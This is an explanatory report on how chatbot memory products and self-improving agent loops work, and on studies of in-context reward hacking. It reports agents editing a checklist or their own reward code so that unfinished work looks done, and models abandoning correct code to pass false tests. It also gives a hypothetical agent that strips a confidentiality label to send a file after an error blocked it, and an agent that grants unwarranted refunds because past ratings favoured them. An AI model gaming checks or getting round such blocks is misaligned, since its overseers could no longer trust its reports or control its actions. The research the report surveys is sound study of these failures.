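Ana's case would go differently with Claude, which by default does not save sensitive topics, including health. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what users gain by turning such topics on. Unless Ana had changed that setting, Claude would probably not save her peanut allergy and might suggest the cookies. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something for this reason, so she would have a chance to change the setting. But the change isn't retroactive, so she would have to mention the allergy again. Claude does not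 save some details, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

The new design also changed how deletion works. With the daily summary, deleting a conversation also removed its content from the summary. Now the notes remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, so the user has to delete the topic as well. But the user can view each file, and a correction in one file applies to every later conversation.

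### Gemini

Gemini uses past chats to generate what Google calls personalized insights. The feature launched in August 2025 with the setting on by default (Search Engine Journal, *Google Gemini Adds Personalization From Past Chats*, 2025). Users could see little of the result until November 2026, when Google began rolling out a Memory summary page. The page sorts details about the user into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and users can edit or delete each detail and see a history of changes (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, 2026). Officially the page is for paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

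A second feature, Personal Intelligence, connects the chatbot to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) explains that the feature started in January 2026 as a test version for paying subscribers in the United States, and that the connections are off by default. Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, asked the chatbot about tires for the family minivan. It suggested all-weather tires because Google Photos held pictures of road trips to Oklahoma, and it read the license plate number from another photo.

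Gemini 3 could take in 1 million tokens, but a user's emails and photos often exceed that many times over. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls the solution context packing. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches for the booking and the flight, then for past restaurant reservations that hint at the user's taste. The software condenses the results and places them in the context.

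Venkatachary acknowledges several kinds of mistakes. A user who likes coffee shops may ask for a trip to Australia and get an itinerary built around coffee. The model may conclude from concert tickets bought for a brother that the user likes heavy metal. It might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. It can also fail to apply a correction, recommending a steakhouse a week after the user said "I don't usually eat steak." In several of these cases, the model retrieved an accurate record but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

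Removing connected-app data from Gemini takes two steps, disconnecting the app and deleting the chats that contain the data. Google explains that if the user only disconnects Gmail, a fact from an email may remain in a past chat, and if the user only deletes the chat, Gemini can find the email again.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write rule | A background process updates a summary; in the older design, the model adds items during a chat | The model writes topic files during a chat | Software derives insights from saved chats |
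| Retrieval | Past chats, files and connected apps, when likely to help | Saved topics; search of past chats on paid plans | Past chats; with permission, Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search |
| What users can edit | The summary, or the list of saved memories | Every topic file | The memory summary, where available |
| Chats that leave no notes | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
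| Default setting | Improved memory off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for individuals, off for organizations; sensitive topics off | Past chats on; connected apps off |

### The idea of a store outside the context

These products divide text between a limited context and a larger store outside it. MemGPT, a research system that Packer and colleagues presented in 2023, made that division explicit by using a technique from operating systems. A computer can run programs that need more fast memory than it has by moving data to and from the disk. In MemGPT, the context served as the fast memory. When the context filled up, the software moved older text into storage. The model could also call functions to save a fact or to search the storage and bring text back.

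ChatGPT's model writes each saved memory by calling a tool named bio, as Dash and colleagues describe. Claude also searches past chats through a function call. Dreaming instead uses a separate process to write memories, so the model talking to the user does not have to select what to keep during the conversation.

### How well memory systems recall and update facts

LongMemEval-S is the most common test of such systems. It has 500 questions, each about a history of dozens of conversations. *RecMem* (2026) reports that these histories average about 115,000 tokens. Some questions require only a single fact, while others require the system to combine information from several conversations, work out dates, or use the newest version of a fact that has changed. Thirty questions can't be answered from the history, and the system should decline to answer them.

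*MemReader* (2026) compares open-source memory systems, including four widely used ones, MIRIX, Zep, Mem0 and Memobase, which scored between 43% and 72% overall and between 53% and 90% on facts that had changed. The best results are now far higher. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) reports that one system answered 479 of 500 questions correctly in one run and 475 in another, or about 95%. On changed facts, it got 69 or 70 of 72 right, depending on the grading instructions. Chanhnourack makes the system and tuned it on all 500 questions, so its accuracy on new questions may be lower. The audit also shows that rankings among the top systems mean little. When the same grader, a language model, judged identical answers a second time, three verdicts changed, which is more than the gap between this system and its closest published rival.

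In one test question, a user asks how many different doctors they have visited, and the evidence is in three of 45 conversations. A simpler system that read the ten most similar conversations found none of the three and answered that there was no record of any visit. A user who saw only that fluent answer could not tell that the search had failed. Chanhnourack's system added a broader search, which found all three conversations. The model then had to treat two mentions of Dr. Patel as one doctor and exclude a colonoscopy the user was only considering.

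The model that reads the retrieved text matters as much as the search. Given the same text, different models scored between 93 and 479, though some also had different tools and instructions. An extra step meant to catch mistakes corrected three wrong answers but changed eleven of 58 right answers to wrong ones.

These scores come from research systems and developer tools. *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, ChatGPT scored 82.8% on recalling facts with the 2026 system, up from 67.9% with the 2025 one. OpenAI's figures are not comparable with LongMemEval scores. LongMemEval's histories are also short for a consumer product. Gemini 3's context window could hold more than eight of them, whereas a regular user's chats, files and emails can outgrow any window.

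*Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact that somebody stated in the conversation, so the test cannot measure whether a system's profile of a user captures how that person reasons. PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), follows 20 invented people whose tastes change with events in their lives, and checks whether the chatbot's replies fit their current tastes. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) extends this to more than 1,000 people and to preferences that they reveal only indirectly. Memora, the test in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), requires a system to avoid using memories that later events have made invalid.

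PersonaMem scores a reply higher for matching what the user wants, whether or not it benefits the user. That is reasonable in a test of personalization. But a developer who uses such a score to choose between memory systems is selecting for replies that fit users' tastes, even if the rule for what to save to memory doesn't measure approval.

### The four conditions in consumer memory

Replies from these chatbots clearly affect some users, who cook the suggested meals and book the suggested trips. The notes and past chats also persist for months or years unless the user removes them. The first and fourth conditions are therefore easy to meet, and the open questions concern the second and third.

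A chatbot's replies can more easily become input for later ones when the system can search raw conversations or connected apps than when it keeps only short notes about the user. Woodward writes that Gemini analyzed the family's past trips and suggested an overnight train journey for spring break. If the family takes the train, the booking confirmation arrives in Gmail and the photos go into Google Photos. The next spring, Gemini can retrieve both as evidence that the family likes trains, although its own suggestion helped create that evidence.

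Nothing in this example favors trains over beaches, so if Gemini had suggested a beach first, the record would show an interest in beaches. The version of the toy memory that recorded every reply drifted in the same way. Such drift is more plausible because, according to Venkatachary's list of known problems, the model tends to rely too heavily on a single interest and to treat a purchase as proof of a preference. The effect is limited because the family can refuse the train and because most of their emails and photos have nothing to do with Gemini's suggestions.

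Selection requires something that favors replies that please users or keep them coming back. None of the three companies describes its write rule that way. OpenAI says memory should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. Anthropic lists everyday context that helps Claude work with the user, such as projects, people and communication style. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes the memory summary as a way to keep responses accurate and relevant. These are stated purposes, and the rules themselves are not public. Dash and colleagues trained open models on the donated data to imitate ChatGPT's write rule, but the resulting notes reached only about 60% similarity in meaning to the real ones, which is too rough a match to rule out a subtle preference for notes that please users.

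Selection can still enter through the preferences that all three systems save. Suppose Ana shows the chatbot a short story, gets a warm reply and answers that she likes this kind of encouragement much more than criticism. A write rule that looks for communication preferences would have good reason to save that. The note then makes later replies warmer. All four conditions hold in this case, with Ana's approval as the selection signal. It also works much faster than the toy memory, because a single sentence in the context can change the tone of every reply that follows. (How far such profiles make chatbots agree with their users is the subject of a later section.)

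Corrections and relevance marks also let users remove what they dislike. Depending on the user, this can make the memory more accurate, by removing errors, or more comfortable, by removing notes that are accurate but unflattering. Some users ask for blunt criticism, and a memory that records this will make the chatbot blunter with them. Retraining on pooled reactions would instead push everyone's chatbot toward the majority's taste.

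Memory can also keep customers even when there is no bias in what it saves. In *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, Google promises replies that become more personal "the more you use it," and a user who switches to a rival starts again with no saved memories. Anthropic and Google both let users import memories from other chatbots, which makes switching easier. A company might still profit from a memory that makes its product hard to leave, but this does not by itself make some replies more likely than others.

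### Memory and training on chats

The companies can use the same conversation both to update a user's memory store and to train a future model. They have separate rules for the two uses, and turning one off does not always turn off the other.

OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Users can turn this setting off and keep memory. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business and education accounts, which may also have memory. Anthropic's help page on memory does not cover training.

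Memory and training are harder to separate at Google. A setting called Keep Activity saves a user's chats and also lets Google train on them. The memory summary works only with Keep Activity on, so users who want the summary must also accept training. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. A thumbs-down then gives Google access to up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats, which it can use to improve its models. This applies even to the thumbs-down that Woodward asks users to send when a reply is too personalized.

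Text from a memory store can become training data. Venkatachary explains that Google trains on prompts and replies, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped produce them. Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Woodward adds that Google first filters or obscures personal data, so the model learns how to find a license plate number without learning the number. Deleting a note later does not undo that training. Deleting a chat also does not remove the copies that Google's human reviewers have already seen, which the company disconnects from the account and keeps for up to three years.

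Memory and training can also reinforce each other. When Williams and colleagues combined user profiles with training on ratings, the model learned which users to target. A company that trains on users' ratings of personalized replies would be doing the same with real profiles instead of invented ones. Filtering out names and numbers would not prevent this targeting, because the traits that predict a good rating are enough for it.

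## Agents that exploit feedback within their context

The feedback loop that consumer memory creates over months can also form within a single session. It requires only software that collects reactions to a model's output and adds them to the context before the next attempt. Developers set up such loops on purpose because a second attempt with feedback is often better than the first. The loops are most common in agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions, such as running code or sending email, and reads the results before acting again.

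Sometimes the measured result improves while something else gets worse. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt gave an early example in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to raise engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The experiment used simulated people, as Jane Pan, He and colleagues note in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a study of essay editing. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes reward hacking during use from hacking that a model learns in training, such as the repeated goodbyes of Meta's chatbot.

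### Output refinement and policy refinement

Feedback can change what a model produces, which is called output refinement, or how it goes about a task, which is called policy refinement.

As an example of output refinement, suppose a bakery has a model write its social media posts. The software publishes each post, counts the comments, then puts the post and the count into the context and prompts the model for a version that will get more comments. If a mild joke about a rival bakery drew many comments, the next post will probably contain a sharper one. Each rewrite is a small, sensible response to the count, but after ten rounds the posts may be insulting, because insults raise the count and nothing in the loop penalizes them.

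To illustrate policy refinement, suppose an agent has to email a report to a client, and the mail program returns an error because the file is marked confidential. The error message enters the context, and the model looks for another way to finish the task. It removes the label and sends the file. The report is unchanged, but the agent has moved from a permitted action to a forbidden one. It used an error meant to stop the task as information about which route to avoid. Each further error in a session gives the agent another chance to do this.

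### Essays that improve only for their judge

Jane Pan and colleagues compared the scores in an output refinement loop with human scores. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both author and judge, under different instructions. The judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers also paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same criteria. Three of them graded each version, and none saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

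With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and leveled off far above the human ones, which fell in the last round. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 grade each version without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not from a general bias toward text written by a model.

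One of the essays describes a student who learns to lead a school speaking team. Over two rewrites, the judge raised the essay's mark for style from 5 to 8 and its mark for detail from 5 to 9, although the story gained almost no new detail. The rewrites changed "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled relentlessly", made the heavy rain torrential, and added two sentences at the end that spelled out a lesson the essay had already taught. Across all the essays, grammar and punctuation was the only category in which human scores kept rising along with the judge's.

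The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge could each see one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations. The scores clearly diverged when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role saw more text than when both saw one round. The researchers suggest that a model given the same history in both roles misinterprets the criteria in the same way, so the judge doesn't detect the author's mistakes. This is plausible, but each combination had only 23 essays, so a real gap could have failed to reach significance.

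GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds, so the loop did improve the essays. However, *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested several models built for judging and found that none produced a net benefit when another model used their critiques to revise its answers. The judges gave high marks to some answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow, and criticized minor style issues in fully correct answers.

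### How reflection uncovers rare ways to cheat

Policy refinement can uncover behavior that almost never appears in a single attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave agents a task in which the only way to earn a high reward was to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. After each failed attempt, the model received its reward and a prompt to reflect on how to do better. The attempt and the reflection stayed in the context for the next try.

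Without reflection, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts. With reflection, it cheated in 2% of 512 series of attempts. Extra tries alone cannot explain this difference. The model's cheating rate without reflection is very probably below 3 in 10,000, so ten independent tries would produce cheating less than 0.3% of the time. The three stronger models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reached rates of up to 97%. However, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o succeeded through reflection alone in the most serious task, which required the agent to change the code that computed its own reward.

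The experiment shows that a test with one attempt per task can miss what an agent will do on its fifth attempt. It is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because honest effort could not earn the reward here. Some models tried to finish the missing work, although the instructions said it was too late.

### Newer models and false test results

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on programming problems where honest work could succeed. Each problem had a few public tests for feedback and a larger set of hidden tests to check whether the program was correct. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that both tests were false. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed, which could be correct or false, and had to submit a new version. The table shows the percentage of correct programs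 over 184 problems.

| Model | First attempt | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving over the rounds when all the public tests were correct, but kept getting worse when two were false. GPT-5's performance went up and down because it tended to change its program to satisfy a false test and then change it back when a correct test failed.

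In one case, a model had to write a program that recognizes prime numbers. Earlier feedback had led it to treat 2 as not prime. When a false test then gave 0 as a prime, the model added a special rule for 0. Such exceptions were rare for most models. In 40 to 70% of cases, most models instead reinterpreted the problem so that the false test made sense, and so solved a different problem.

Calling this reward hacking is debatable. A human programmer who fails a test may also conclude that they misread the problem, and the model had no warning that tests could be wrong. The result still matches the essay experiment in that the model gave up a correct program for a worse one because the worse one scored better on the visible measure.

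Training affected how strongly the models followed false feedback. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3 8B better at revising programs, and the number of revisions that hacked a false test rose from 229 to 855. The count exaggerates the change, because it includes only revisions that also passed all the correct public tests, which a model that programs better does more often. But the trained model also lost 12% of its initial accuracy over eight revisions. When the researchers added examples with false feedback to the training, the count fell to 85 and accuracy rose during the revisions, but the model scored slightly lower on a separate set of problems with reliable tests.

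The early findings therefore hold for models from 2025, although stronger models hack less in some tasks and more in others. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the essays, where the failure came from poor judgment of quality. Success in the checklist task required finding a trick, and the stronger models found it more often.

### Whether models learn from the rewards they see

Other researchers use the same loop to make models more capable. In what they call in-context reinforcement learning, a model with fixed weights gets higher rewards as its context fills with past attempts and their scores.

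*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains. After each attempt, the software adds the model's answer to the context with a number labeled "Reward". It then prompts the model for another answer, alternating between an instruction to try something different and one to build on the best attempts so far. One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and also supplied the rewards, rating each step of its solution from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 could still be reached.

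After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of 100 problems. Picking the best of many independent attempts reached 49%. Two older methods, in which the model writes comments on its own work instead of receiving only numerical rewards, reached 44% and 47%. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so a user who can't check the answers would get worse results. Performance dropped when the researchers replaced every reward with zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context.

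The loop also worked on simulated science experiments and short-story writing. For the stories, GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards, and a separate model compared the finished stories with those from other methods. Against the method closest to the essay experiment, it chose the loop's stories 86% of the time. Because this model took no part in the loop, the result is some evidence of real improvement. It does not show whether the stories kept improving in the later rounds, when human graders rated the essays worse.

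Rewards can come from agreement among a model's own answers. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each practice question eight times. The software treated the most common answer as correct, told the model which attempts matched it, and asked the model to reconsider its reasoning. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a hard mathematics contest from 7.9% to 18.8%. But if most of the eight answers share a mistake, the software marks the mistake as correct and any right answers as wrong. The gains also faded as the context grew. On another contest, Qwen3-8B fell below its starting score in the sixth and tenth rounds.

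In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rewards matter. They kept a model's past attempts in the context but altered the rewards next to them. In one version, good attempts had low rewards and bad ones had high rewards. In others, the rewards were random or missing. Qwen-3.5-9B improved by nearly the same amount in every version, on two sets of programming problems and on simulated science experiments. On programming, it did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones, so the rewards had some effect.

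They then gave six models the same five past attempts for each of 60 programming problems, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. The true scores helped more than both the reversed and the random ones in only 14 pairs. In 133 pairs, past attempts helped but true scores had no clear advantage, and in the other 213, performance did not improve. This comparison is slightly biased against finding a benefit from true scores, because it counts a tie as no effect, and problems that a model solves under every condition always end in a tie.

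A more direct test measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B copied any of ten past programs. The model reproduced one of them in 16% of its answers when it had not seen them, and in 34% when it had. Showing the programs without scores raised the worst one's share of answers from 0.7% to 3.1% and the best one's from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding the true scores lowered the worst program's share to 2.5% and raised the best program's to 3.0%, but most of the increase in copying came from simply seeing the programs.

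Song and colleagues thus disagree with Kwon and colleagues about what happens without informative rewards. Their studies used different models and tasks. A context full of zeros also differs from one without scores, because it marks every attempt as a failure. Song and colleagues found that about 29% of the attention components they examined in one model responded differently to high-scoring and low-scoring answers, far more than chance would produce. This shows that the scores affect the model's internal processing, but not that they determine its next answer.

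The disagreement matters for the third of the four conditions, the selection signal. A model that copies its context almost regardless of the scores would behave like the toy memory. Its attempts would drift if the software kept all of them, and would move toward high scores if the software kept only the good ones. The software's rule for what to keep can therefore provide the selection signal even when the model barely uses the scores.

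### Whether the prompt supplies the goal

One objection is that these experiments show only that agents follow instructions. On this view, if a developer asks an agent for more engagement and it achieves this with toxic tweets, the developer asked for the wrong thing and can fix the problem with a better prompt.

This is largely right about the tweets, and it also applies to the checklist task, where the software repeatedly prompted the model for ways to earn more reward. It does not fit the essays, because the judge's scores diverged from the human graders' scores even though the author, the judge and the graders all used the same criteria. It also does not fit the programming problems, which described the correct behavior in full. The models departed from that description because of later feedback.

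In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed models in small grid worlds, games in which an agent moves from square to square. The prompt left out the goal and listed only the current grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves. Each game had an observed reward and a hidden one that measured what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent could take a shortcut that the designers considered unsafe. All four models preferred the shortcut, whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of observed reward but only 13 of hidden reward.

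In another game, a boat was supposed to complete laps of a course, but GPT-5-mini sometimes moved back and forth over one rewarded square instead. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45. A reasoning version of the same model reached that maximum without any stated goal. The researchers conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause of the failures.

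The shortcut game supports them better than the boat game does. In the boat game, before it received the instruction, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −20 on the observed reward, lower than on the hidden reward, so it was failing at the game rather than exploiting it. The reasoning version earned the most of both rewards. A model good at maximizing its observed reward would have completed the laps.

A better reply is that the objection explains where a goal comes from, but not what the feedback loop adds. In the checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never cheated when given a single attempt, but sometimes did when given repeated feedback. None of the four conditions requires the goal to come from the model. The owner of a thermostat chooses the temperature, but still needs to know how the thermostat will behave if its sensor is faulty. Better prompts can reduce the harm, as the boat game shows, but a developer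 would have to foresee each side effect to forbid it.

### Where the optimizer lies

If a model with fixed weights raises some measure through a feedback loop, the optimizer could be the model itself or the whole system of model, software and environment. Which one it is affects what a safety test should examine.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* supports the wider view. It defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that contains "both that which is being optimized and that which is doing the optimizing". Its examples of physical optimization include a team building a house. In the essay experiment, such a system would include the author, the judge, the draft and the software that passes text between them.

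A procedure called best-of-n shows why this view is useful. Software has a model write n drafts, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model never sees the scores, and its weights and context stay the same between drafts, but the selected drafts get higher scores as n grows.

Suppose the quality of the drafts is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scorer measures it perfectly with one exception. One draft in a hundred contains a trick that earns a score of 100 although the draft is worthless. The chance that none of n drafts contains the trick is 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n honest drafts has an average quality of 100n/(n + 1). The average quality of the selected draft is therefore

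0.99ⁿ × 100n/(n + 1),

and its average score is higher by 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), because the trick earns 100 points whenever it appears.

| Drafts (n) | Average score of the selected draft | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 36.2 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten drafts helps a great deal, but with a hundred drafts the choice mostly favors those that exploit the scorer's flaws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, when the scorer is imperfect, true quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of such methods. It also offers a way to find the stopping point. Examining the model alone would reveal nothing unusual, because the optimization happens when a draft is selected, and the model writes the hundredth draft just as it wrote the first.

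Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. Selection compares many options and picks one, as best-of-n does. Control acts in the world and corrects its course as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile. Demski gives examples rather than a formal definition, and some loops fall between the two. The programming agents are closer to control, because each program replaces the last and the next test result guides the revision. GPT-5's results look like those of a controller with an unreliable sensor, since the model followed whichever test it had seen last.

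Demski was responding to work on mesa-optimizers (trained models that are themselves optimizers) that covered only selection. A safety review limited in the same way would look for models that search through options internally, and it could miss a model that does no such search but follows feedback step by step to a harmful result.

The experiments show that developers can reduce feedback exploitation by changing either the model or the setup around it. Jane Pan and colleagues changed only how much of the history each role could see, not the weights, and the clear gap between the judge and humans disappeared. When Chen and colleagues changed the weights but kept the same loop, hacked revisions fell from 855 to 85. Because the setup can cause or remove the problem, testing the model alone cannot show that a product is safe.

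In these loops, the change lasts only as long as the context, so the fourth condition holds for a single session. Many agents now also save lessons from one task to use in the next.

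## Agents that learn from notes on their own past tasks

Suppose a shopper asks a browsing agent for the date of their first purchase at an online store. The agent answers with a date from the account page's table of recent orders, which doesn't include the first purchase. Without memory, the agent will probably make the same mistake next time. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that avoided this mistake because notes from earlier tasks led it to open the full order history.

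The idea goes back to *Reflexion* (2023). After an attempt, a Reflexion agent turns a score or a pass/fail result into a short written summary, which the software adds to the context for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, success on household tasks in a text game rose by 22 percentage points. Reflexion treats the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as the model's weights combined with its notes. On this view, an agent learns whenever its notes change. Reflexion's notes help an agent retry the same task, while later methods keep notes for use on different tasks.

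### One cycle of ReasoningBank

ReasoningBank starts with an empty store. For each new task, it goes through these steps:

1. The software compares the task's description with those of past tasks and picks the most similar one.
2. It adds the notes from that past task to the agent's instructions and asks the agent to consider, at each step, whether each note is useful.
3. The agent works on the task, with a limit of 30 steps on websites.
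4. The same language model, now acting as a judge, reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
5. The model writes up to three notes. After a success, it explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it explains how to avoid the mistake. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and some advice, which should not depend on a particular website or request.
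6. The software adds the notes to the store. It never merges or deletes any.

The fourth step is the least reliable. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge's label was right 72.7% of the time. If the agent succeeds on half its tasks and the judge is equally likely to mislabel a success and a failure, more than a quarter of the tasks it labels successes are really failures. Surprisingly, the agent's success rate barely changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%.

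Giving the agent notes from four past tasks instead of one lowered its success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks without notes, 49.7% with notes from one past task, and 44.4% with notes from four.

### Gains and costs

The main test was WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. In the last column, the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing its notes. The score comes from one of those attempts, picked at random.

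| Model | No notes | Notes | Notes from five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

With notes, the software processed about 53,100 tokens per task, including those used by the judge and the note writer. This was only 4% more than without notes, partly because agents with notes needed fewer steps. In one case, notes about category filters cut a search for men's shoes from 29 steps to 10. Making five attempts per task takes far more computation and adds only two or three percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, notes helped less, raising the success rate from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

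More recent work also improves the procedure that writes the notes. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), one agent revises this procedure while another uses it to build the context. The paper compares this method with *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which uses a fixed cycle of generating, reflecting and curating. The newer method reached higher training accuracy with about a fifth as many practice attempts and trained 13.6 times faster.

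### Stored answers, stored programs and methods

When notes raise an agent's score, the gain may come from stored answers, programs or methods. A stored answer helps only if the same question comes back. A stored program can solve every problem of the same form, and a method, such as checking whether a list is complete before reading a date from it, can help with tasks that look quite different.

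*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on this question. A model works through a series of problems and keeps a compact set of notes, again without an answer key. One version rewrites the notes after each answer. The other looks up the three most similar earlier problems and updates the notes before answering. The researchers also tested the same detailed instructions, including how to write and run Python code, with a memory that stayed empty, to show how much of a gain comes from the instructions alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the better of the two memory versions.

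| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty memory | Instructions and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | GPT-4o | 20.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
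| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |

GPT-4o's score on the Game of 24 jumped to 99% because it stored a program. Early in the series, it wrote Python code that tries every arrangement of the four numbers, and it reused that code for nearly every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and hardly improved. The jump therefore depended on one discovery, and the code doesn't help with other kinds of puzzle.

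The contest has only 30 questions. Claude went from 7 correct answers to 15, but four of the eight extra answers came from the instructions alone. GPT-4o went from 6 to 12, and memory accounted for only one of the six extra answers. Claude's gain from memory looks more like the result of a transferable method, because the questions differ and the notes contained general strategies. With the setup that scored best, Claude used an average of 1,831 tokens per question, about five times as many as with the plain prompt.

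Ouyang and colleagues also tested their agent on tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website, where the share of correct steps rose from 31.9% to 36.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weaker evidence that the method generalizes than it seems, because the agent saves notes during the test, so a note may come from an earlier task on a similar site.

How much notes help also depends on the model that uses them. When Suzgun and colleagues gave smaller models notes from larger ones, the results were mixed. GPT-4o-mini did worse on the contest with either memory version than with the plain prompt, partly because it stored too many wrong or incomplete solutions. DeepSeek R1 and o1, which reason at length before answering, improved little or inconsistently.

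Stored programs can also carry security flaws into later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), agents handled an ordinary request, such as unpacking an archive, and could save their code as a tool. They then received a similar request for which a tool without safety checks would be dangerous, because the archive might contain a file designed to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents handled the second request unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of these failures came from a flaw in the saved tool, and others from using a sound tool without the necessary checks.

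### Task success as a selection signal

ReasoningBank meets all four conditions for the loop by design. The agent changes websites and code, and the record of each attempt goes to the model that writes the notes. The judge's label determines whether that model recommends the approach or warns against it, and the system stores the note. A selection signal was hard to establish in consumer memory, but here the developers supply one so that the agent repeats what worked.

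Learning from past tasks goes wrong when the feedback leaves out something important. Shao and colleagues gave a customer service agent a record of past actions and customer ratings. An action counted as successful if its satisfaction score was at least 90. Refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy 2% of the time. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded the customer's latest order and cited the success rate as its reason.

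That decision involved two mistakes. The agent generalized from refunds for problems like late packages to a customer who had only asked a question. It also ignored the cost to the company, which the ratings did not measure. Comparing only similar requests could correct the first mistake but not the second, because customers may well give high ratings for refunds they don't deserve.

The researchers tested seven models on 40 such cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In one run, GPT-5 followed the record to a bad decision in 14 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without memory, no model made a bad decision in any case. The stakes mattered for some models. Claude, for example, made the bad choice in all ten service cases but in none of the finance ones, and it told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services although its record favored reassurance.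 The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the counts measure how closely models follow a misleading record but not how often one would arise.

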